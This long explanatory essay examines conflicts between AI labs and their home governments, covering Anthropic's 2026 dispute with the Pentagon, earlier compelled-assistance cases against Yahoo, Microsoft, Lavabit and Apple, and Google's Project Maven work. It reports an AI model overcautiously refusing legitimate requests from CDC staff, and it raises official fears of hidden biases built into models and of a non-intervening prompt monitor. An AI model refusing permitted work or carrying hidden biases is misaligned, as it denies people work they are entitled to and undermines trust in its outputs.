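# When an AI lab's interests diverge from its home state's security demands

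## What it means for an AI lab and its home state to diverge

An AI lab is a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. Governments are among its customers and want much the same things from a model as banks and programmers do, but they also make law, and the lab's home state has far more power over it than any other. The home state is the one whose law the lab cannot escape, because its headquarters, staff and assets are there. A security demand is a state's request or order to a firm, made in the name of defence, intelligence or national security. The interests of the lab and its home state diverge when the lab, if free to choose, would respond to such a demand differently from the way the state wants.

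For long stretches, a lab and its home state do not diverge. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, the main product of the San Francisco company Anthropic, in 2024. The Pentagon (the US defence department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) gave the firm a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it added a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit that followed their falling-out, recounts this history. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, but the two sides fell out over two uses: weapons that attack without a human deciding each attack, and mass surveillance of Americans.

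A firm can turn down a foreign ministry and lose only that sale. Refusing its home state is riskier, because that state also decides what the firm may sell to everyone else. It can withhold export licences, keep its other contractors from using the firm's products, or prosecute. The firm also cannot easily move away. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with offices in San Francisco, and it applied to sell shares to the US public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Moving its models to another country would itself be an export, and the US government has already required a licence for such an export once.

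The home state has a democratic argument as well as power, because voters choose the government and hold it responsible for defence, but do not elect its software suppliers. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and disputed only how that principle applied to the two uses. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls the underlying worry "supplier boundary control", meaning that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal can change what an army can do in practice. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* describes light regulation of US labs as a bargain with the caveat that the government would in time demand to become the "ultimate power user" of what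 they built.

### Four kinds of demand

A state may want to use a product for something the supplier would rather exclude. For example, an air force that bought software to sort drone video may ask to use the results to help choose targets. The broadest such demand is for "any lawful use", a contract term that lets the government use a product for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the supplier. In January 2026, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put that term into every contract for AI services.

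*Give us access* is a demand for something the firm holds, such as a customer's messages or the means to unlock a phone. With AI, it may be the model itself. For example, an intelligence agency might ask a lab for a new model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, so that it can run the model on its own classified network. Model access means who may use a model, when, and whether they use it through a service or hold its weights.

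A home state can also demand that a lab withhold its models from others. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the firm's own foreign employees, could have access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the step unprecedented. The department ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

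A demand to keep silent usually accompanies another demand. An agency might take a customer's data, for example, and forbid the firm to tell the customer. Sometimes only the state is secretive. Anthropic announced the June directive on the day it arrived, but the government did not publish the text (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). Sometimes both parties want secrecy. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials and companies were working together on secret safety measures. As a result, outsiders hear about the demands that reached a court or a newspaper, but seldom about those that a firm met quietly.

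### What pulls a firm the other way

A lab's most obvious interest is money, which it can gain from a defence contract and lose when a public fight with the government frightens other buyers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its dispute with the Pentagon could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

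Foreign customers complicate the relationship between a lab's interests and its home state's. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026), in *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场*. About 47% of sales came through distributors such as Amazon and Google. Both are US companies, so the US government can also affect the lab's income through them.

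Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, meaning everyone else. When the June directive took effect, businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller powers to negotiate guarantees of access and to hedge with open-weight models, which anyone can download. A lab whose foreign customers take that advice loses sales because of its government's decision. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, tells investors that the government can shut Anthropic down.

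A supplier may have a different reason to object, based on safety and reliability, because it knows how its product fails. Software that labels trucks well in clear daylight may label them badly through dust. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in domestic surveillance it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. This is a serious objection, but it does not determine who should decide. The Pentagon also tests models, knows its operations better than the supplier does, and may reasonably accept an imperfect tool when the alternative is a tired analyst.

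Staff and founders have views of their own. In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone video. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports that some AI researchers have committed themselves never to work for the Pentagon. The study, which draws on surveys and interviews of business leaders, also finds that the Pentagon's way of contracting is a significant reason firms stay away, so those that do are not necessarily acting on conscience.

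Founders matter most where they keep control. Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters after the company lists. Its charter requires it to weigh a public purpose, the responsible development of AI, against its shareholders' financial interests. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the board. These arrangements protect the founders' policy from impatient investors but not from the government.

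A firm that refuses its home state's demands risks penalties there, but complying may also expose it to liability. If it hands over data stored in another country, it may break that country's law. If a wrong label leads to a death, the maker of the labelling software may have to answer for it in court. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

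### Three controls a supplier can hold

Suppose a company sells an army a program that scans drone video and draws a labelled box around each truck, boat or person. The company does not want these labels to trigger an attack unless a human has reviewed them. After delivery, its options for preventing that depend on which of three controls it holds.

An AI lab can limit by contract how the army uses its model, usually through a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. If the army runs the model on its own machines, the lab cannot see how the army uses it and has to learn of a breach from a journalist, a whistleblower, or the army itself. The lab can then end the contract, sue, or decline to supply the next version, but it cannot stop the army from using the copy it already has.

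Anthropic was in this position with the Pentagon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's policy on military use was "a purely contractual limit". The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once it was deployed. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not intervene.

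A lab is further removed from the government's use of its model when it supplies the model through an integrator, a contractor that builds other firms' products into government systems. US forces reportedly accessed Claude through the defence platform of one integrator, Palantir, during an operation in Venezuela in January 2026, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). In such an arrangement, the integrator rather than the government accepts the usage policy, and the lab may hear of an operation second-hand or not at all.

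Contract terms still give a lab some control over how the government uses its models. Officials read them and lawyers advise on them, and the Pentagon would hardly have spent months trying to remove two restrictions that it felt free to ignore. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* also describes draft procurement rules under which AI vendors would grant the government irrevocable rights to any lawful use. These rules would remove that control at the point of sale.

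The company can instead build the limit into the product. It can train the software without the label "person", or have it return no label when its confidence is low. A built-in limit applies to every use, including secret ones, without anyone having to report a breach. But the company can't see how the software is used after delivery or adjust the limit remotely. The limit also can't distinguish between users. Software that draws a box around a truck gives the same output to a rescue team and a strike cell, so it must serve both or neither. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who had legitimate reasons for asking, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A customer that holds the weights can also remove the limit by retraining the model.

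Governments bargain over an AI model's built-in limits as they do over contract terms. Biddle (2026) revealed through a freedom-of-information lawsuit that the US military had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI answered that the phrase was not in the contract it signed (Direct Message News, *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract*, 2026).

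The company can instead run the service itself. The army sends video to the company's servers and gets labels back. The company can then log each request, check it automatically, suspend an account, or switch off a whole region. SpaceX has this kind of control over where its Starlink satellite internet works. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards detect some harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. With Fable, Anthropic also required that it keep customer data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around its safeguards. Even so, the company sees only what passes through its servers, such as the truck and its label, and not what an officer does with the label afterwards.

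Running the service lets a supplier cut customers off, which also exposes it to orders to do so, as the June directive showed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans.

The distinction between these controls has already decided an argument in court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in March 2026 that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. A supplier could do that if it ran the service, but not if it had handed over a fixed copy. The government backed away from the claim once Anthropic had given evidence that it could not reach deployed models. Michael also feared hidden biases inside the model, which are harder to rule out because a supplier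 could build them in before delivery. Testing reduces that risk without removing it. But every lab's models carry the same risk, and the government's case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted. The district court rejected that case in August 2026. A divided appeals panel upheld the firm's designation as a supply chain risk in September, Nolan reported.

### What each side can do

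A firm that dislikes a security demand has five options:

- Comply, with or without a public objection.
- Bargain over terms, by allowing some uses and holding back others.
- Refuse, and accept the loss of the contract or worse.
- Leave, with or without help for the customer in moving to another provider, which Anthropic offered the Pentagon.
- Sue, and ask a court to block the demand or the punishment.

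The state, for its part, has five levers:

- Cancel the contract and buy elsewhere, which the judge in the Anthropic case, Lin (2026), expressly left the Pentagon free to do.
- Exclude the firm from other government work, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic with its 2026 designations.
- Compel help, through a court order or a law such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put government orders ahead of a firm's other customers.
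- Restrict exports, and so decide which foreigners may buy.
- Prosecute the firm or its officers.

A state needs little justification to cancel a contract, since any buyer may change supplier. Its other measures affect the rest of the firm's business and need a legal basis that a court can examine. A state that depends on a single supplier has more reason to use compulsion than one that has several good suppliers and can manage without any one of them.

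Disputes that look alike in the headlines can differ in four ways. The first is what each side wanted, since the public quarrel is often wider than the demand itself. The second is what control the firm held when the demand came. A firm that has already handed over its product has far less power to refuse than one that runs the service. The third is what the state did, as opposed to what it threatened. The fourth is what changed afterwards in the contract, the product or the law, because a firm that wins its lawsuit can still lose the customer, and a state that gets its contract term can still receive the next model late.

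## Court fights over forced help: Yahoo, Apple and Microsoft, 2007–2018

US authorities have ordered technology firms to hand over things they already hold, such as a customer's email, and to build something new or remove a safeguard from their own products. Both are compelled assistance, meaning help that a court or agency orders a firm to give against its will. Courts have long enforced orders to hand things over, and a firm that fights one usually loses. The law on orders to build something or remove a safeguard is unsettled, because the best-known case ended before the judge could rule.

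### Yahoo's secret directives

In August 2007 Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the government conduct warrantless monitoring of people it reasonably believed to be abroad, and issue directives requiring communications companies to help. On November 8 the government served directives on Yahoo, then one of the largest email providers, and Yahoo refused the same day. Its lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, wrote that the directives might violate the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, because they could cover Americans who were abroad or who wrote to someone there.

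Zwillinger's letter, filed with the court in *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (Olsen, 2008), also gave a commercial reason for Yahoo's refusal. The law's protection against lawsuits would expire in February 2008, but a directive could run for a year, and people were already suing telephone companies over other warrantless surveillance. A court order would give Yahoo immunity, so the company limited its refusal to helping "absent a Court Order".

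The government went to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees intelligence surveillance and sits mostly in secret. On April 25, 2008, the court ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo appealed and asked for a stay, which would pause the order during the appeal. On May 9, the U.S. Department of Justice asked the court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, but only if the court denied the stay and Yahoo still did not begin to comply within 24 hours (*Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt*, 2008). Judge Reggie Walton denied the stay the same day (Walton (2008), in *In re Directives to Yahoo! Inc*). Yahoo (2008) told the court that it had begun surveillance on May 12, so it never paid a fine.

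The doubling of the fine mattered more than its starting amount. The NZ Herald calculated that by the end of the twelfth week the total would have reached about $7.2 billion, Yahoo's revenue for all of 2008. The appeal ruling came more than fourteen weeks after Yahoo gave in, so the company could not have held out until then. The Justice Department later defended the threat by pointing out that it sought penalties only after Yahoo had argued its case, lost, and still not complied.

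On August 22, 2008, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review rejected Yahoo's appeal in *In re Directives*. The judges accepted that a provider could defend its customers' rights as well as its own, because the law let it challenge a directive's legality. But they held that the government needs no warrant to gather foreign intelligence on foreign powers or their agents abroad, and that the government's safeguards for Americans were reasonable. Yahoo had to argue against some of those safeguards without seeing them. Its lawyer had not been allowed to take notes on page 70 of the lower court's opinion, which concerned the kinds of help Yahoo would have to give.

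The court published a version of its opinion in January 2009 with the company's name blacked out. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2014) released the briefs and other papers only in September 2014. By then the government had, with the court's permission, shown documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to hand over customer information, according to the ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*. Yahoo's defeat thus weakened those companies' bargaining position without their customers knowing.

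### Microsoft's email in Ireland

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a customer's email in a drug investigation. Microsoft gave investigators the account records it kept in the United States, but refused to produce the messages, which it kept in a data centre in Dublin. It accepted that a US court could order it to hand over email, but argued that a US warrant does not reach property in Ireland and that investigators should ask the Irish authorities for help under a treaty. The government replied that the search would take place in the United States because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the messages from there.

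The district court upheld the warrant on July 31, 2014 and later held Microsoft in contempt. The two sides had agreed on the contempt finding so that Microsoft could appeal, and the company paid no fine. In July 2016 the federal appeals court in New York ruled for Microsoft, holding that the 1986 law behind the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, which heard argument on February 27, 2018.

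Before the Supreme Court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which became law on March 23, 2018, and requires providers to produce data in their possession, custody or control wherever they store it. The government obtained a new warrant, and on April 17 the Court dismissed the case as moot. Microsoft had supported the bill, which settled a question that had exposed the company to conflicting laws and lets providers raise some objections on behalf of foreign customers. But the government got the power it wanted less than two years after losing in the appeals court. The same rule probably covers prompts typed into a chatbot, so an AI lab could not protect them from a US warrant by storing them in Frankfurt.

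### Lavabit's encryption key

Lavabit was a small encrypted email service whose customers included Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents on US surveillance in 2013. That summer the FBI obtained an order to record data about one account's traffic, then demanded the private key that protected every customer's connections. The owner, Ladar Levison, resisted until a court began fining the company $5,000 a day. In August 2013 he surrendered the key and shut the service down, so there was no further traffic for the FBI to read.

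Lavabit both complied and closed, though people often remember it as having closed instead of complying. The case is a weaker precedent than it looks, since the appeals court that upheld the contempt sanctions in 2014 did so mainly because Lavabit had not raised its main arguments in time. Few firms could follow Levison in closing, because a company with shareholders, thousands of employees and long contracts cannot realistically shut down in a day, as a small company run by its founder can.

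An order to produce a key resembles an order to produce email, because the firm already has the key. But the order for a key has a much wider effect, because whoever has the key can read the traffic of customers who aren't under suspicion. The Justice Department returned to this point in its fight with Apple.

### Apple and the All Writs Act

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered his work iPhone and had both a warrant and the consent of its owner, the county, to search it, but did not have the passcode. The phone imposed growing delays between attempts and might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would disable these protections so the FBI could try passcodes by computer. Only Apple could supply such software, because an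 iPhone runs an operating system only if it carries Apple's electronic signature.

The order rested on the All Writs Act, a law of 1789 that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help the FBI install a pen register, a device that records the numbers a phone dials. Lower courts drew three questions from that case:

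- How close is the firm to the matter under investigation?
- How heavy a burden would the order put on it?
- Does the government need its help?

The government argued that Apple was still closely connected to the phone because it had designed the lock, licensed the software, approved every update and backed up some of the phone's data as late as October 2015. Apple replied that it did not own the phone, had no existing way into it, and had nothing to do with a crime that was over. In New York Telephone, by contrast, suspects were using the company's own lines.

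The parties fought hardest over the burden on Apple, which had estimated that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) pointed out that Apple had more than 100,000 employees and offered to pay the costs. It also relied on Mountain Bell, a 1980 case in which the federal appeals court for the western states had upheld an order making a telephone company program twelve computers to trace calls. That decision bound the judge in California, and the department argued that it showed writing code could not be an unreasonable burden in itself.

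Apple (2016) answered that "programming" had meant a technician typing at a teletypewriter, and that the telephone company already had the tracing system and used it for its own purposes. Apple, by contrast, would have to create an operating system it considered too dangerous to exist. The government was plainly right about staff time, since a few weeks' work is trivial for one of the world's richest companies. Apple's better argument was about the kind of work and how often it would have to do it.

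The government said it wanted software for a single phone, and that the software need never leave Apple's headquarters. Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple engineer, testified that once the software existed, adapting it to another phone of the same model would probably take minutes. James Comey, the FBI's director, told Congress that he would "of course" use the act again in future cases. This testimony supported Apple's argument that the requests would not stop at one phone, although a judge could still have decided that each later request deserved its own hearing.

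Apple also argued that the order violated the First Amendment. It said that code is a form of expression, so forcing it to write and sign this software would make it endorse a view it rejected. The government replied that the order required functional code for a commercial product and affected speech only incidentally. Apple's claim was novel, and if a court had accepted it in full, many ordinary rules about software might have become open to challenge.

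Apple and the government also disagreed about what Congress's inaction meant. A 1994 law, known as CALEA, requires telephone carriers to make their networks ready for wiretaps, but it exempts "information services" and does not let agencies dictate how companies design their equipment. The Obama administration had considered asking Congress to extend the law but dropped the idea in October 2015. Apple argued that this showed the FBI was asking a judge for what it could not get from Congress. It cited an August 2015 email, reported by the Washington Post, in which Robert Litt, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, wrote that the mood in Congress "could turn in the event of a terrorist attack". The government replied that a bill Congress never passed does not imply a prohibition.

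### The Brooklyn ruling and the withdrawal

Another magistrate judge reached this question first. On February 29, 2016, in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist*, Orenstein (2016) refused to order Apple to unlock the iPhone of Jun Feng, who had pleaded guilty in a methamphetamine case. This should have been an easier case for the government, because Feng's phone ran an older operating system that Apple could get past without writing a new one, and Apple had unlocked phones under court orders at least 70 times before.

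Orenstein held that an order is not "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" if it grants a power that Congress has considered and declined to give. Otherwise, he reasoned, the executive could get from a judge a power that Congress had unanimously voted down. He conceded that inaction by Congress means little by itself, and relied instead on its record of proposals and hearings. His reliance on that record is the most contestable step in the ruling, since members of Congress may leave a bill alone for many reasons, including a belief that existing law already covers the matter.

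He then found that all three New York Telephone questions favoured Apple. He acknowledged that the burden would be reasonable if only unreimbursed costs counted, but he also counted Apple's objection to undermining a feature it sold to customers. He had asked the government whether its theory would let a court force a drug maker that opposed the death penalty to supply lethal injections, and got no direct answer. On necessity, he noted that the government had told another judge in the same district that it had technology for getting past iPhone passcodes.

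A magistrate's ruling does not bind other courts, and the government appealed on March 7. On March 21, the day before the hearing in the California case, the Justice Department asked to postpone it because an outside party had shown the FBI another way into the phone. On March 28 it reported that the FBI had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. In April someone gave investigators the passcode to Feng's phone, and the government dropped that case too. No appeals court ever decided whether the All Writs Act can force a firm to weaken its own product.

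### Ordering a lab to change its model

For an AI lab, an order to produce a customer's stored prompts is like the order to Yahoo or Microsoft, and the lab would probably have to obey. An order to retrain a model so that it stops refusing certain requests is closer to what the FBI wanted from Apple. The lab's engineers would have to build a model that the lab considers unsafe, and anyone who obtained a copy could use it for other purposes. The All Writs Act would not suit an army well, because it supports a court's existing work, such as a search warrant, and an army that wants help with targeting has no warrant to enforce. In 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act instead.

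The arguments about burden would still matter under other laws, and a lab might be in a weaker position than Apple. In New York Telephone, the court counted the company's own regular use of pen registers against it. Apple could say that it had never built anything like the software the FBI wanted. Labs regularly retrain their models, and some, like Anthropic with Claude Gov, already make separate versions for national security customers. A government lawyer would argue that one more version is routine work. The lab would have to show that the limit the government wants removed matters, for example because the model makes dangerous mistakes without it.

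Instead of forcing a lab to change its model, a state could also demand the weights. In a footnote to its brief against Apple, the Justice Department suggested that Apple could hand over its source code and signing key if it preferred not to write the software, citing the Lavabit case. Apple called the security implications "catastrophic". This approach would be easier with a model, because a government with the weights and skilled engineers could remove the model's limits itself. But the laws used against Yahoo and Microsoft cover communications and customer records. They do not give the government a general right to take a company's product, so it would need another legal basis to demand the weights.

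Even a lab that lost in court would keep some practical leverage. A judge can easily tell whether Apple has unlocked a phone, but it is much harder to tell whether a lab has retrained a model as well as it could, or whether the model fails in ways that nobody has tested. A government that forced unwilling engineers to do the work would have to rely on their skill and candour, so it has a reason to bargain first.

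## Google and Project Maven, 2017–2026

Yahoo, Apple and Microsoft fought legal orders, but Google faced none over Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme. It competed for the work, won it, and gave it up because thousands of its employees objected. Google's executives and the Pentagon wanted much the same thing, and the main disagreement was within the company.

### What the Pentagon bought

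Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, founded Project Maven on April 26, 2017, with a memo titled *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, so Work told a new team to label footage and obtain algorithms that would detect and classify objects and alert analysts. The team would start with the campaign against Islamic State and add software to existing military systems in 90-day rounds. It had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

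Project Maven used ordinary computer vision. People mark objects by hand in stored footage, engineers train a model on the marked frames, and the model picks out similar objects in new footage for an analyst to check. In 2017 the Department of Defense said the project would focus first on 38 classes of object, chosen for the fight against Islamic State.

Google won its part of Project Maven in September 2017. The Pentagon contracted with ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Virginia, which brought Google in as a partner. This arrangement hid Google's role from the public. Google's sales staff also secured terms barring either side from issuing a press release without the other's consent.

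After the news broke, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Emails from September 2017, which The Intercept published in *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), put the total at $25–30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. Aileen Black, a member of the sales team, wrote that as the programme grew, spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, but it could also mean the whole programme's budget. Either way, Google's sales staff expected Maven to become a large programme.

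Google executives also hoped Maven would lead to a larger Pentagon contract. Black connected it to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, which became a contract worth up to $10 billion, and called the Pentagon's fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless". In the same exchange, Fei-Fei Li, then Google Cloud's chief scientist, worried about what would happen if the press decided that Google was secretly building AI weapons.

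### The staff letter

Google employees learned of the project from an internal mailing list in late February 2018. On March 6, Conger and Cameron (2018) made it public in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) then reported the role of ECS Federal. Google said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only".

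That assurance was hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's earlier announcement that analysts had used Maven for drone strikes against Islamic State. The algorithms in those first strikes were probably not Google's, since the company's own timeline had Air Force analysts testing its software from June 2018. But Google did not explain in its statement how it would keep the military from using its labels for strikes too.

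By April 4, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018), and by mid-May the number was close to 4,000 (Gizmodo, 2018). The signatories wanted Google to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (The Washington Times, 2018). About a dozen people resigned. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter of support.

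Those who left had different complaints. Some thought that humans rather than algorithms should do work that could lead to someone's death, and some wanted Google to stop all military work. Several told Gizmodo that executives had become less open with staff and less willing to listen.

Google also claimed that it was supplying only open-source software, which anyone may download. If so, the Pentagon could have kept using the software without Google's consent, and the company could have withheld only its engineers' labour. That labour was still valuable, because a Google team had visited Beale Air Force Base in California, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the analysts who would use the software, and the company's engineers kept improving it with the military.

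Employees had asked Google to cancel the Maven contract. On June 1, 2018, Greene told her staff that Google would not renew it. The company would keep working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019, and it made no promise to refuse other military AI work, according to The Intercept (2018).

Even then, Google kept some involvement in the project. In early 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email that another technology company would take over the image recognition work and run some of it on ordinary cloud servers rented from Google. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reported that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor.

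### Four excluded uses, and the JEDI bid

On June 7, 2018, Google published seven principles for its AI work and a list of four applications that it would not pursue:

- technology that causes or is likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks;
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to injure them;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
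- technology whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The staff letter had asked for a ban on warfare technology, but Google adopted a narrower ban whose wording was open to interpretation. Software that labels objects in video might not count as a weapon, because its main purpose is to save analysts time, and Google had already described Maven as non-offensive. The company also said it would consider whether it was providing a general-purpose tool or a custom product, which helps explain why renting servers to Maven's next contractor passed the ethics review. Google alone interpreted these commitments, no outsider could enforce them, and the company could change them at any time.

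On October 8, 2018, Google dropped out of the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a $10 billion cloud contract that its sales staff had hoped to win. In a statement carried by The Spokesman-Review in *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race*, Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles and that parts of the contract required certifications it did not have. Firstpost reported that Google's provisional certification covered government data of "moderate" sensitivity, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances.

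Google's withdrawal from the JEDI contract is poor evidence that it would give up a large sum on principle, because it might well have lost anyway and it withdrew the week bids were due. The exit also did not last. The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft in 2019, cancelled it in 2021 after a legal fight with Amazon, and in December 2022 divided the replacement among Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

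### The Pentagon's complaint and Microsoft's answer

Defence officials objected more to Google's choice of whom to work with than to losing it as a supplier. Google had opened an AI research centre in Beijing in December 2017, and in 2018 the press revealed Project Dragonfly, its plan for a censored search engine for China. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that November he had a hard time with companies that tried to enter the Chinese market but did not want to work with the US military. In March 2019 he told a Senate committee that Google's work in China indirectly benefited China's armed forces. Google replied that it was not working with the Chinese military and was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, recruiting and healthcare.

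Dunford's charge of indirect benefit is weaker than it seems, because Google publishes much of its research and any army can read it. The comparison with Dragonfly was harder to answer. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that the search engine would probably breach several of Google's new principles, including the one on surveillance. Google was willing to consider censoring search results for an authoritarian government, so it was badly placed to lecture its own elected government on ethics. Many of the employees who had opposed Maven also opposed Dragonfly, which Google later abandoned.

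Officials such as Robert Work also argued that better analysis of drone video could save American troops and civilians as well as help kill enemies. Software that spots a child whom a tired analyst would miss would be humane. But the Pentagon has published no measurement of whether Maven had that effect.

Microsoft also faced employee dissent but responded differently. In October 2018, while the company was bidding for JEDI, some employees published an open letter urging it to withdraw. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied on October 26 in a blog post, *Technology and the US military*. He wrote that Microsoft wanted the people who defend the country to have its best technology, and that a company that left the market would have less say in how armies use AI. Employees who objected could ask to move to other projects.

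The following month the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth about $480 million to adapt HoloLens, a headset that lays digital images over what the wearer sees, for soldiers in training and combat. On February 22, 2019, dozens of employees signed a letter asking Microsoft to cancel it. They wrote that they had not agreed to build weapons, and that letting people change teams did not help engineers who never learned what their work was for. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied a few days later that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

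Nadella's answer is a clear version of the democratic argument for the home state. It also makes Microsoft predictable, which helps a government plan, because the company will not reconsider its position with every new use. The argument's weakness is that voters elect a government without approving everything its army does, and secrecy often keeps them from finding out. Microsoft kept the HoloLens contract. In 2021 the Army agreed to buy up to about $22 billion worth of headsets, but the programme had technical problems, and in 2025 Microsoft passed it to the defence company Anduril.

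### Maven without Google

The public record doesn't show that Google's decision slowed the programme. The Pentagon allocated another $100 million to Maven in April 2018, while the staff letter was circulating. Amazon was already running some of Maven's workloads. ECS Federal later received a $142 million Maven contract for drone and satellite surveillance. Poulson found in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon had since deleted the contract's public record. Palantir, which sells mostly to governments and has no comparable objection to military work, was the main beneficiary.

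Palantir's Maven Smart System does much more than label video. It shows drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one screen, where officers can also plan strikes. The Army awarded Palantir a $480 million contract for the system in 2024 and raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion in 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the system a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding, as Brian Hudson noted in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

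The military had begun using Maven's algorithms well before that. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, dates their arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopter fire killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected Barakat's account and has not released the results of a second review.

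In that case the software found a vehicle, as its makers intended. People had to decide who was inside, and faster detection may have left them less time to do so. Shabibi also studied Somalia, where civilian harm rose after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. Any claim that Maven caused the rise is less sound, because the number of strikes that used Maven is classified and the Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

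The Maven Smart System was central to the war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to officials, the Pentagon relied on the system to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours. After a month the total had reached 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). By July, the US commander in the region was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

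### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and the pharmacy next to it. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and Klare puts it at more than 170.

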